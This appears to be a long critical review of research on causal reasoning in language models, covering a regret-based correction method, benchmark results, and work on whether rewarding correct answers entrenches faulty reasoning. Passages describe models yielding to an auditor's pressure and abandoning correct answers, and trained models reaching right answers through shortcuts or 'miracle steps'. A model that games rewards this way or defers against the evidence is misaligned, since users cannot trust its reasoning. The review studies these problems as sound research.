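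On this point the algorithm does worse than the rules for iterated revision. Under the Darwiche-Pearl postulate C1, an outcome that two theories both predict cannot change their order of plausibility. The regret method's count goes up whenever the robot's own theory succeeds, even if a rival predicted the same outcome. If the weights represent how plausible the robot finds its arrows, the method allows strengthening that C1 forbids.

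### Single outcomes and distributions

Chang and Geng could give a better reply. They define epistemic regret as a difference between distributions, so one package falling as predicted does not make it zero. A false model may get many single outcomes right and still predict the wrong rate, and enough trials will reveal the difference.

That is true of the loss, but the algorithm uses the counts, not the loss, to change the graph, and the two can conflict indefinitely. Suppose workers choose shelves from the whole warehouse by lottery and paint them red. The robot predicts that seven packages in ten will fall, and four in ten do. Its regret stays at 0.18 nats however many trials it runs. Its confidence in "red → fall" settles at 0.4, because four results in ten support the arrow. Since 0.4 lies between the thresholds, the robot never removes the false arrow, even with unlimited data from sound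 experiments.

Raising θ_min above 0.4 would remove this arrow, but it would also remove true ones. If a slippery coating raised the rate of falls from 5 per cent to 25 per cent, the robot's confidence in "coating → fall" would settle at 0.25, and the robot would discard a real cause. The problem is that the robot counts how often packages fall after the treatment but doesn't account for how often they would have fallen without it.

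A small change in the experiment corrects this. Suppose the workers paint half of the shelves in the lottery red and the other half grey. A fall from a red shelf supports the arrow, and so does a grey shelf that keeps its package. With equal numbers of each, the robot's confidence approaches

½ + ½ [P(fall ∣ do(red)) − P(fall ∣ do(grey))]

The difference in brackets is the effect of colour. In the warehouse it is zero, so confidence settles at 0.5 whatever the overall rate of falls. For the coating, tested in the same way, the difference is 0.2 and confidence settles at 0.6. A θ_min of 0.55 would remove the false arrow and keep the true one. The regret method could prevent entrenchment in this case, but only with a balanced experiment and a threshold above one half. Neither version of the method requires either condition.

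*Trivium* instead gives each candidate graph a probability and updates it as results come in, so an outcome that two graphs predict equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged. This removes the problem with the counts, but telling the graphs apart still requires experiments for which they predict different outcomes.

### Does a positive loss lead to a correction?

Chang's proof does not mention counts or thresholds. It mistakenly infers a non-zero gradient from a positive loss. A gradient shows whether a small change would reduce the loss, and it is zero at a minimum even if the loss there is positive.

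The warehouse example has such a valley. Suppose the robot's graph has only two variables, colour and falls, and the robot can either keep or remove the arrow between them. It predicts from the rates it has observed and chooses shelves using only its graph. The task loss is the share of packages lost beyond the unavoidable one in ten, and the experiment is to paint randomly chosen shelves red.

| Graph | Shelves the robot uses | Task loss | Regret | Total loss if λ = 1 |
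|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "red → fall" | Grey | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Without it | Any | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |

Removing the false arrow increases the total loss, because the arrow was helping the robot avoid the dock. An agent that minimised this loss would keep the arrow unless λ exceeded about 1.6, at which point the penalty for bad causal predictions would outweigh the extra packages lost. The true graph would have a lower loss than either graph, but the robot cannot reach it until its model includes the dock as a variable. The discovery procedure in the May version has the language model propose new variables, so success depends on whether it proposes a suitable one.

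Chang and Geng narrowed the claim in May. Their lemma now applies to a learner "with gradient access", and they say they do not train any policy end to end. The narrower claim is more accurate, but it has little bearing on the agent they describe, which keeps its language model fixed and changes its graph by comparing counts with thresholds. Even a learner that followed gradients could stop at a local minimum.

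Only the first half of the proof holds. It shows that an agent with the wrong graph has positive regret on at least one intervention. This follows from the definitions, and it is the main advantage of the regret method over outcome reward.

### The experiment the robot never runs

The regret in the proof covers interventions the agent could make, but the robot can calculate regret only for those it has made. If it only repaints red dockside shelves red, its measured regret stays at zero, and its log could equally have come from a robot with a true theory.

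The robot has no reason to look for more evidence if it only wants to keep its loss low, and it may have a reason not to. Painting a quiet-end shelf red would add 1.03λ to its loss, while repainting a dockside shelf in the same colour would add nothing. If the robot chose its actions to keep this loss low, it would avoid the experiment that could correct its mistake, much as people in Rich and Gureckis's task avoided the bees that could have taught them the rule. A designer can prevent this by using the penalty only to revise the graph and choosing experiments on another basis, such as how much the agent expects to learn from them.

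Chang and Geng reply that the agent explores, and so tries every value of a variable infinitely often. That would be enough in the warehouse, because a robot that had to try both colours would eventually have a dockside shelf painted grey, predict a fall rate of 0.1 and find that it was 0.7. But the algorithm has no rule that makes the robot try both colours. It divides a goal into subtasks and acts on each, and an agent whose goal is to keep packages on shelves has little reason to load a shelf by the dock.

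Guaranteeing exploration would not be difficult. Before one load in every ten, a lottery could pick the shelf and a coin toss could decide its colour. After about 2,000 loads, the robot would have around a hundred trials with red paint. By Chang and Geng's formula, 98 trials are enough to tell the true fall rate of 0.4 from the predicted 0.7 with 95 per cent confidence. Some packages would break, since half of the shelves in the lottery stand by the dock.

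With such a lottery, the method's guarantee about distributions does apply, provided that painting changes only the colour, the robot sees every outcome and the fall rates don't change. To remove the false arrow, the robot also needs a revision rule that compares the two colours, like the balanced count above.

*Trivium* explicitly requires exploration. Its theorem about repeated episodes assumes that every test of an unresolved common cause yields at least a fixed minimum of expected information. Repainting a dockside shelf red yields none, so the theorem would not apply to a robot that did nothing else. The paper acknowledges that its experiments do not check whether this condition holds.

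The program Chang ran also departs from the rule in the proofs. Under that rule, an agent adopts part of a graph only once further tests would teach it little and the measured effect is large enough. The program instead adopts the most probable graph in every episode where its uncertainty is below a fixed limit. This makes its commitments easier to reverse, which helps against entrenchment, but the theorems do not cover the program.

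*Trivium* also assumes that the truth is among the candidate graphs from the start. If the robot's list left out the dock, the robot could still learn from the lottery that paint makes no difference. It would then drop its false belief but have no true explanation to replace it.

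## What the regret method's experiments show

Chang tests the regret method mostly on language models that read short stories about cause and effect. In these tests, the model receives a written critique instead of seeing its prediction fail. The tests therefore measure how a model responds to correction, but they do not show whether an agent would discover its own mistake by experiment.

The main tests, run between January and April 2026, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and a Claude Sonnet model. As of December 2026, all six are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

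### 1,360 stories with the answer "no"

The stories come from *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark co-authored by Chang, with 5,147 cases covering all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Contributors wrote about 920 initial cases, language models produced variations on the best of them, and a core team of 40 people reviewed the results. Each case contains a story, a causal claim, the correct label and an explanation of that label. In one story, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A model that credits the ball for the better scores makes the same mistake as the robot with its red shelves.

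Chang uses 1,360 of the cases about interventions. In each, a correlation makes the claim look valid, but the correct answer to "Is the claim causally valid?" is "no". An answer of "yes" counts as rung collapse.

| Model | Share of claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.9% or 1.5% |

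Chang reports an error rate of 0.9 per cent for Claude, while Geng and colleagues report 1.5 per cent. Chang also reports an accuracy of 98.5 per cent, which leaves some answers unaccounted for. The February version calls the model Sonnet 4.5 in some places and Sonnet 3.5 in others. The model identifier it lists is for Sonnet 3.5, and the May version also uses that name.

The correct answer is always to reject the causal claim, so a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score. Geng and colleagues checked for this with 100 other cases, half of them valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected all the invalid claims but accepted only 60 per cent of the valid ones. Claude Haiku 3.5 accepted 40 per cent. It rejected the claim that striking a match had caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen was also necessary. Geng and colleagues report no such check for Sonnet 3.5, so its low error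 rate may partly reflect a general tendency to reject causal claims.

The way the benchmark was built may also have helped Claude. Its makers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the labels of the first cases, and revised cases that scored badly. This would tend to remove cases whose labels Claude disputed. Chang suggests a different explanation, that Claude's training penalises unsupported causal claims.

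Language models also make this kind of error on CLadder, a benchmark that poses its questions with symbolic causal graphs. The three models that Chang and Geng tested on both benchmarks made about three times as many errors on CLadder as on the other. More capable models again made fewer errors, except that GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, did worse than the much older GPT-3.5. Chang and Geng take this exception as a sign that training on outcomes entrenched a shortcut, but a small model could do badly for many other reasons. These results support the claim that language models confuse correlation with causation, but they don't show that outcome reward causes the confusion.

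### "Are you sure?" against an auditor's critique

In the second experiment, Chang returned to the claims that each model had wrongly accepted and tried two follow-up prompts. The generic prompt showed the model its previous answer, asked whether it was sure and told it to critically re-examine the causal link. The other prompt told the model that it had judged the claim incorrectly, presented a critique from a "senior auditor" and asked it to judge again.

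| Model | Errors corrected after "Are you sure?" | Errors corrected after the auditor's critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 77.6% |

Chang left Claude out because it had made only 12 errors. Chang concludes from the last two rows that models with stronger reasoning resist generic doubt but respond to a specific causal criticism. Chang calls this pattern "epistemic stubbornness".

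The two prompts differ in too many ways to support that conclusion. Only the second told the model that it was wrong, and since the only possible answers were "yes" and "no", a model that believed this had to switch. The critique was also the benchmark's own explanation of the correct label, so the prompt gave the model both the answer and the reason for it. One critique, about a student who used a study app, opens with "Causal attribution is invalid". In AGM's terms, the second column shows how often a model satisfied the success postulate when an auditor contradicted its answer.

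Chang acknowledges that the test measures whether a model can take in a correction it is given, and that a deployed agent would need to get the critique from another source.

### Critiques written without the answer

The May version adds a fairer test, run in April. GPT-4o wrote critiques after reading only the story and the tested model's reasoning, not the correct label. It discussed causal structure in some critiques and avoided causal terms in others that were equally detailed. Chang and Geng also varied whether they told the model that it had been wrong. To check for *false reversals*, in which a model abandons a correct answer, they gave each model the same prompts in about 49 cases where it had answered correctly.

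| Follow-up prompt | GPT-4 Turbo: errors corrected | GPT-4 Turbo: false reversals | GPT-5.2: errors corrected | GPT-5.2: false reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Told it was wrong, no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| Told it was wrong, benchmark's critique | 89.4% | 6.1% | 92.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o's causal critique | 55.9% | 0% | 93.1% | 0% |
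| GPT-4o's non-causal critique | 34.5% | 0% | 92.1% | 0% |
| Told it was wrong, GPT-4o's causal critique | 84.7% | 10.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, most of the auditor's advantage came from the statement that the answer was wrong. That statement alone corrected 81.8 per cent of the errors, and adding the benchmark's critique raised this to 89.4 per cent. Without the statement, GPT-4o's causal critique corrected 55.9 per cent, hardly more than asking "Are you sure?" did.

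The causal critique clearly beat the non-causal one for GPT-4 Turbo, by 21 percentage points. In a separate comparison of equally rich critiques, the gap was only about six points, 58.7 per cent against 52.8. For GPT-5.2, the non-causal critique did better in that comparison, 74.5 per cent against 69.9, and the table shows almost no difference. So there is some evidence that causal content helps GPT-4 Turbo, but no evidence that it helps GPT-5.2.

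### False reversals and harm to weaker models

Telling a model that its answer was wrong did the most damage when the answer was correct. This statement alone made both models abandon about 30 per cent of their correct answers. GPT-4o's critiques alone caused no such reversals, so Chang and Geng recommend using them without the statement.

That recommendation may rest on an easy test. If the correct answers came from the same 1,360 stories, they were all "no". A critique that points out a possible confounder also supports "no", so it gives the model no reason to change its answer. A better test would use valid claims, where needless suspicion could turn a correct "yes" into a "no".

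An earlier check in the May version has a simpler fault, which is that its percentages don't fit its sample size. It reports false reversal rates of 0.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 8 per cent for GPT-5.2 after a causal critique, but with 20 correct answers per model, each rate must be a multiple of 5 per cent.

Chang and Geng also give totals for 5,996 trials of structural critique, in which the models were initially right 94.5 per cent of the time. The critique corrected wrong answers in 1.6 per cent of trials and made right answers wrong in 2.0 per cent, so accuracy fell slightly. It fixed almost three in ten errors, but there were so few errors that rare reversals of right answers outweighed the gain. An agent that applied such critiques to all its beliefs could end up with more false ones than before.

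A more demanding version of the method can hurt a weaker model. Chang and Geng asked models to draw a causal graph before answering again. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's correction rate from 80.0 to 84.8 per cent, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 96.6 to 84.9 per cent. GPT-3.5 produced a readable graph every time but apparently could not reason from it.

### Comparison with other prompting methods

Chang and Geng compared the regret method with five alternatives on GPT-4 Turbo's 170 errors. *Self-consistency* takes the majority answer from three attempts, *best-of-N* takes the most confident attempt, and *Self-Refine* has the model criticise and revise its own work. GPT-4o judged whether the final reasoning still relied on a correlation.

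| Method | Errors corrected | Reasoning still shows rung collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Regret method, without the correct label | 64.1% | 4.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 52.9% | 26.5% |
| Equally rich non-causal critique | 37.9% | 32.0% |
| Self-consistency | 30.8% | 63.3% |
| Best-of-N | 15.9% | 70.0% |
| Self-Refine | 14.8% | 55.0% |

The last three methods rely on GPT-4 Turbo's own judgement about cases it had just got wrong. As Chang and Geng point out, a majority vote only reinforces an error that most attempts share. The non-causal critique is a better comparison, and the regret method beat it by 26 points. This is the best evidence that causal criticism can improve a model's answers, although it covers only one model and cases where the correct answer was "no".

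The 4.1 per cent figure is harder to interpret. After the causal critique, 35.9 per cent of the answers were still wrong, so in at least 31.8 per cent of all answers the model must have accepted an invalid claim without the judge finding rung collapse. Perhaps the models identified the flaw but disregarded it in their answers. Geng and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 cases. The models identified the flaw 77 to 91 per cent of the time, but in about half of all cases they identified it and still gave an answer that disregarded it. GPT-4o, for example, agreed that national wealth explains why countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, but then said that the evidence weakly supported a link.

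The judge may also have missed errors, and the regret method can only penalise errors that it detects. In another test by Chang and Geng, a judge that could read the stories detected rung collapse in only 37 of 102 cases that a model had got wrong. A judge that saw only the causal graph extracted from the model's reasoning detected it in 14. Chang and Geng cite the difference as evidence that the stories don't leak the answer, since reading them made the judge stricter.

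In *CausalT5k*, Geng and colleagues overstate the comparison by writing that the regret method cut rung collapse from 55–70 per cent to 4 per cent on the 1,360 cases. The 55–70 per cent is the rung collapse that remained after the three weakest methods were used, and all the figures come only from GPT-4 Turbo's 170 errors.

### Results that change between runs

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4 per cent of its errors in the first run and 53.5 per cent in April. GPT-5.2's correction rate rose from 24.5 to 93.8 per cent. According to a footnote in the May version, GPT-5.2's error rate on the 1,360 stories had also risen, from 3.7 per cent to about 99 per cent, although the prompt and scoring program were the same.

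Chang and Geng suggest that the provider may have changed the model, and they compare results only within a run. The data may also be faulty. If GPT-5.2 really accepted nearly every claim it read, it would be odd for it to withdraw 94 per cent of them when asked whether it was sure. An error in collecting or scoring the first answers would produce the same pattern. This run also had only about ten correct answers, so the 49 used to test GPT-5.2 for false reversals cannot all have come from it.

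In the April figures, GPT-5.2 does not resist generic correction at all, so GPT-4 Turbo is the only clear example of stubbornness. Even GPT-4 Turbo yields easily in other conditions. When Geng and colleagues challenged its answers to 304 cases, it abandoned 37.9 per cent of its correct answers and fixed a third of its few wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way so often that its accuracy dropped from 96.7 to 27.3 per cent. Chang's *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* reports that a prompt's tone affects how far models drift under pressure, so some of the response to a "senior auditor" may be deference.

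### Disputed labels

In 42 of the 1,360 cases, at least four of the six models failed, and in six cases all of them did. Chang marks three of these six for review by independent experts. One of the three concerns the claim that price caps on grain caused shortages. The story describes merchants cutting their shipments in response to the cap, and the benchmark's explanation repeats this mechanism but calls the causal claim unjustified. Only two of the six models changed their answer after the auditor's critique, and the other four may have been right not to.

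At least two more of the six labels are open to question. In one case, a student does badly on a quiz, starts using a study app and then improves. The student suspects that the improvement is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low score to be followed by a more ordinary one. All six models agreed with the student, and the benchmark marks them wrong. But according to the benchmark's own explanation, regression to the mean makes it impossible to credit the app, which supports the student's doubt. Chang defends the label on the grounds that, without a control group, the student cannot establish regression as the cause either.

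The other case is the claim that the Weimar government's monetary policy caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s. The benchmark labels this claim invalid because it neglects other causes and what would have happened under different policies, although the claim does not say that monetary policy was the only cause. All six models accepted the claim at first and dropped it after the critique. Chang presents this as a complete success, but the models could equally have given up a well-supported belief because an auditor told them to.

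Chang and Geng estimate that at least 0.22 per cent of the labels are wrong and that the true share could be 1 to 2 per cent. For the benchmark as a whole, Geng and colleagues report 94 per cent agreement on the correct label after the final review. The 6 per cent disagreement exceeds GPT-5.2's original error rate of 3.7 per cent. Wrong labels matter most for the strongest models, because they make up a larger share of those models' few recorded errors. They matter less to the comparison of prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, whose 170 errors include only three of the cases marked for review.

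### The simulation

In a separate experiment, Chang and Geng tested the entrenchment claim more directly, without language models. They simulated the case that the separation theorem covers, in which X and Y share a hidden cause, C. Two learners went through 500 episodes in each of 20 runs. One learned from outcomes alone, while the other used RLER, the multi-episode form of the regret method, and could learn from interventions.

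| | Outcome-only learner | RLER |
|---|---|---|
| Final confidence in the false arrow from X to Y | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Final confidence in each true arrow from C | 30% | 99% |
| Cumulative regret | 349.22 | 8.82 |

The outcome-only learner's regret averages about 0.7 per episode, while RLER's averages less than 0.02. This matches the warehouse example, where the outcome-only learner becomes almost certain that red shelves make packages fall, while RLER finds the dock.

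The results barely varied across the 20 runs, because the rules that the programmers gave each learner largely determine what it ends up believing. The simulation illustrates the separation theorem and shows that a program can carry out the method in a small world, and that rewards can strengthen a false belief in a learner built to respond that way. But the two learners differed in both evidence and reward. An outcome-only learner that had recorded the same interventions might also have dropped the false arrow, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of the regret penalty.

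### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The regret method is meant for an agent that succeeds with a false belief, but the correction tests all start from wrong answers, which an outcome reward would also have penalised. To test the central claim, researchers would need to collect correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning, penalise the reasoning, and see whether the model does better on new cases where the fault leads to a wrong answer.

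Chang and Geng come closest to this when they use RLER with language models. A judge scored the reasoning in each attempt, and they compared a sound version of the procedure with a deliberately flawed one. Their theory predicts that the sound version will better distinguish good reasoning from bad. When they tested GPT-4o on 132 cases, the difference was in the predicted direction but tiny (0.0020 in one run and 0.0004 in another), and it did not reappear in a larger sample of 466 cases.

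Chang and Geng also checked whether the judge's score could pick out the best of several attempts at the same question. Choosing the attempt with the highest-scoring reasoning gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 79.5 per cent, compared with 81.1 per cent for a random choice and 84.8 per cent for a perfect one. Across eight such comparisons, choosing by score did worse than chance in six, mostly by small margins. Chang and Geng interpret this as evidence that the quality of reasoning and the correctness of answers are independent, as they would expect if models are often right for the wrong reasons. They concede that the score may carry no useful information. The experiment cannot distinguish between these readings because it has no independent measure of which attempts were well reasoned.

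### Work by other researchers

No outside group appears to have published a replication or a critique of the regret method. *Trivium*, Chang's own follow-up, adds a pilot with real language models, consisting of one run of 500 episodes and three of 100. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses CausalT5K only as test material for a different problem.

*CausalityCheck* independently supports the starting point. It tested 18 language models on a different set of causal problems and found that they still misidentify chains of causes and fall back on empirical inference. It did not test whether causal criticism corrects these errors.

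## Does rewarding correct answers entrench bad reasoning?

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) argues that rewarding correct answers entrenches bad reasoning, because the reward also reinforces whatever reasoning produced the answer. The experiments on the regret method did not train any language model on outcome reward, so they did not test this claim. Other researchers have studied the question more directly, mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the answer and people can check the steps. They agree that trained models sometimes reach correct answers by faulty reasoning, but disagree on whether rewarding correct answers makes this more common.

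### Grading answers and grading steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on grade-school word problems in several ways. For each version, human annotators checked 200 solutions with correct answers for wrong steps. Each version made 96 attempts at a problem, and either a majority vote or a separate grading model chose among them.

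| What the model learned from | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Answers only | Grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
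| Human-written solutions | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two versions got about the same share of answers wrong, but the one trained only on answers reached its correct answers through faulty reasoning far more often. This shows that rewarding answers teaches sound reasoning less well than human solutions do, but not that the reward made the reasoning worse, because Uesato and colleagues give no figure for the answer-only model's reasoning before training. Their closest before-and-after comparison is the model that learned from human solutions and then from answers. Its rate of faulty reasoning rose from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent, which is well within the disagreement between annotators.

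The graders trained only on final answers also did better than expected. Their ratings of individual steps agreed more closely with human judgements of those steps than with whether the final answer was correct. A model can therefore learn something about reasoning from answer labels, although Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the problems they used.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems and about 800,000 human labels for solution steps. The grader trained on these labels picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2 per cent of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it did so for 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a grader trained on answers and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

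These results show that step labels make a better grader. They provide little evidence about entrenchment, because Lightman and colleagues scored the chosen solutions by their answers and did not use the graders to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### The case that outcome reward improves reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, so it is rewarded more often.

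Their proof concerns GRPO, a standard training algorithm. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem and gets a reward R of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates each attempt's *advantage*, where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the probability that sound reasoning gives the correct answer, and β the same probability for faulty reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are:

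- Sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- Faulty reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Training favours sound reasoning if sound attempts are more likely to reach the correct answer (probability α) than faulty ones (probability β). Suppose the share of sound attempts, p, is 0.4, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the average reward is 0.48 and its standard deviation, σ, is about 0.5. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by σ, so sound attempts have an average advantage of 0.84 and faulty ones −0.56.

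Chang and Geng are right that each spurious success earns the full reward. In this example, a faulty attempt that reaches the correct answer has an advantage of 1.04, the same as a sound one. But four in five faulty attempts fail, and the penalties for those failures outweigh the rewards for the successes.

However, the average can hide a successful shortcut. A faulty method that worked seven times in ten would have an average advantage of 0.44, so training would at first make it more common. It would become less common only once the group's average reward rose above 0.7. If it worked as often as sound reasoning, training would not favour sound reasoning over it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

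Wen and colleagues introduced a measure called CoT-Pass@K to test the argument. It is a stricter version of Pass@K, a common measure of the probability that at least one of K attempts has the correct answer. When K is large, "base" models, which have not been trained on outcomes, often match or beat models that have. Yang Yue and colleagues inferred in 2025 that the training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues reply that lucky answers inflate the base models' scores. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if its written reasoning, or "chain of thought", is also correct. Suppose that four of eight attempts have the correct answer but only one of those four has sound reasoning. If two of the eight are drawn at random, Pass@2 is 79 per cent and CoT-Pass@2 is 25 per cent.

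Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with rewards for correct answers, using another language model to judge the reasoning. On competition problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained version kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The base model could not have memorised the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a set that included many physics questions.

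They also tracked reasoning during a training run of their own. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising, whereas entrenchment would have made it fall. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Outcome reward can do little about these flaws, because when every attempt in a group has the correct answer, all the rewards are equal and no attempt has an advantage over another.

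### Replies to Wen and colleagues

The most direct reply is that the judge may miss errors. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that when researchers inserted errors into solutions, the judges accepted almost as many solutions as before. The measure might therefore reflect something other than soundness, such as how complete a solution looks. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand, but mostly in cases where the base model had reached a correct answer by flawed reasoning. Such checks can confirm the errors the judge found, but they can't show how many it missed in the trained model's solutions.

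There is also doubt about how often luck explains a correct answer. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers in a random sample of outputs inspected by hand. If that is true of base models in general, lucky guesses cannot account for much of their success at large K. The choice of model matters too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists among the sceptics' evidence that even spurious rewards improve Qwen2.5, the family that Wen and colleagues tested, so some of the gain may have little to do with rewarding correct answers.

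Later work supports Yue's view that training mostly selects from what a model can already do. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined 40 problems that trained models solved more reliably than their base models. In 26 of them, the trained model's solution had an identifiable decisive step, and in each case the base model had used that step correctly in a successful attempt. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a small model through 13 stages of outcome training. The model's accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, but planted reasoning errors were no easier to detect from its internal activity at the end than at the start.

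These findings imply limits on what outcome reward can add, but they are compatible with Wen and colleagues' main claim. A model that uses its best reasoning more often reasons better in practice, even if it has learned nothing new.

### Where faulty reasoning persists

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to rate the reasoning behind a small model's correct answers at several points in training. The reasoning improved substantially on hard problems that the model learned to solve. On other hard problems it stayed poor, even though the model occasionally found the correct answer and received the reward. Across three small models, this second group made up between 17 and 30 per cent of the hard problems.

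One such problem asked for the volume of a region in which no coordinate may be negative. The model described the region as a flat square and gave it two corners with negative coordinates. It then calculated an area of 256 and multiplied by one eighth to get 32, which was the correct answer.

The bad reasoning on these problems persisted but did not become dominant, since the models still solved them less than a tenth of the time. Outcome reward was probably not the main obstacle either, because neither supplying more correct attempts nor training the model directly on correct solutions helped. Chen and colleagues instead blame the model's internal representation of these problems, which it acquired before the training on outcomes began.

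Reasoning deteriorated in one model that works with both images and text. *AutoRubric* (2025) reports that the model's rate of inconsistent reasoning stayed above 20 per cent and rose between steps 160 and 280 of outcome training. Chang and Geng would expect this trend. However, the evidence is thin, because GPT-4o judged only 100 solutions per stage and the count was not limited to solutions with correct answers.

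Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined how a small outcome-trained model reached correct answers by unsound methods. Sometimes it tested a few cases and declared a general rule, or made an unproven assumption that happened to be true. In a "miracle step", it abandoned a failing argument and wrote down the correct result. They suspect that memory contributes to miracle steps. When they made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent for problems with other kinds of unsound solution.

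Stronger models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 32 problems that the small model had solved only that way. GPT-5 reasoned badly in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. Because of how the problems were chosen, these rates are probably much higher than on ordinary problems.

Mang and colleagues then trained the same base model with a reward for its reasoning instead of the outcome reward. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. The share of the 2024 competition problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. These results support penalising bad reasoning more strongly than the regret method's own experiments do, because the penalty changed how a model learned. They do not show that outcome reward had made the reasoning worse, since the comparison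 is between two trained models. But mistakes that made no difference to the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the longer and more detailed solutions.

### How a process reward is calculated

A process reward usually comes from a second model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution, while *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the lowest of them.

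Suppose a warehouse has loaded 16 of its 64 shelves, and the task is to find what fraction is loaded. The two solutions below differ only in their second step. The faulty step comes from Mang and colleagues, and the grades are invented.

| Step | Sound solution | Grade | Faulty solution | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fraction is 16/64. | 0.98 | The fraction is 16/64. | 0.98 |
| 2 | Divide both numbers by 16. | 0.95 | Cross out the 6 in both numbers. | 0.05 |
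| 3 | The answer is 1/4. | 0.97 | The answer is 1/4. | 0.97 |
| Product | | 0.90 | | 0.05 |
| Lowest grade | | 0.95 | | 0.05 |

Both solutions get an outcome reward of 1. If they were the only two attempts in a GRPO group, both would have an advantage of 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. If the products were used as rewards instead, the sound solution would have an advantage of 1 and the faulty one an advantage of −1, so training would discourage crossing out digits.

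The result depends on the source of the grader's training labels. Human experts would mark the crossed-out digits as an error, but their time is expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a model continues each partial solution several times and the latest step is graded by how many continuations reach the correct answer. The baseline grader in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses eight continuations. After the digits are crossed out, the partial solution already contains 1/4, so all eight would probably give that answer and the faulty step would get a perfect grade. Because this method judges a step by its results, it can miss a spurious success just as outcome reward does.

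### Grader errors and costs

Human labels have a similar gap. Lightman and colleagues chose convincing solutions with wrong answers for their labellers to grade, so only 14 per cent of the graded solutions had the correct answer. A grader trained on these labels therefore gets few examples of bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

Mang and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well three graders detected correct answers with faulty reasoning. A grader scores 1 if it flags every faulty solution and no sound ones. An existing process reward model scored 0.38, and a general model with a list of common faults scored 0.55. Their own grader, which had a separate marking scheme for each problem, scored 0.69, but about 18 per cent of the correct answers it gave full marks still had faulty reasoning.

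People also disagree about whether reasoning contains errors. Uesato and colleagues' reasoning error rate of 19.8 per cent for the model trained only on answers is an average across two annotators. The rate would be 7.9 per cent if both annotators had to find an error, and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

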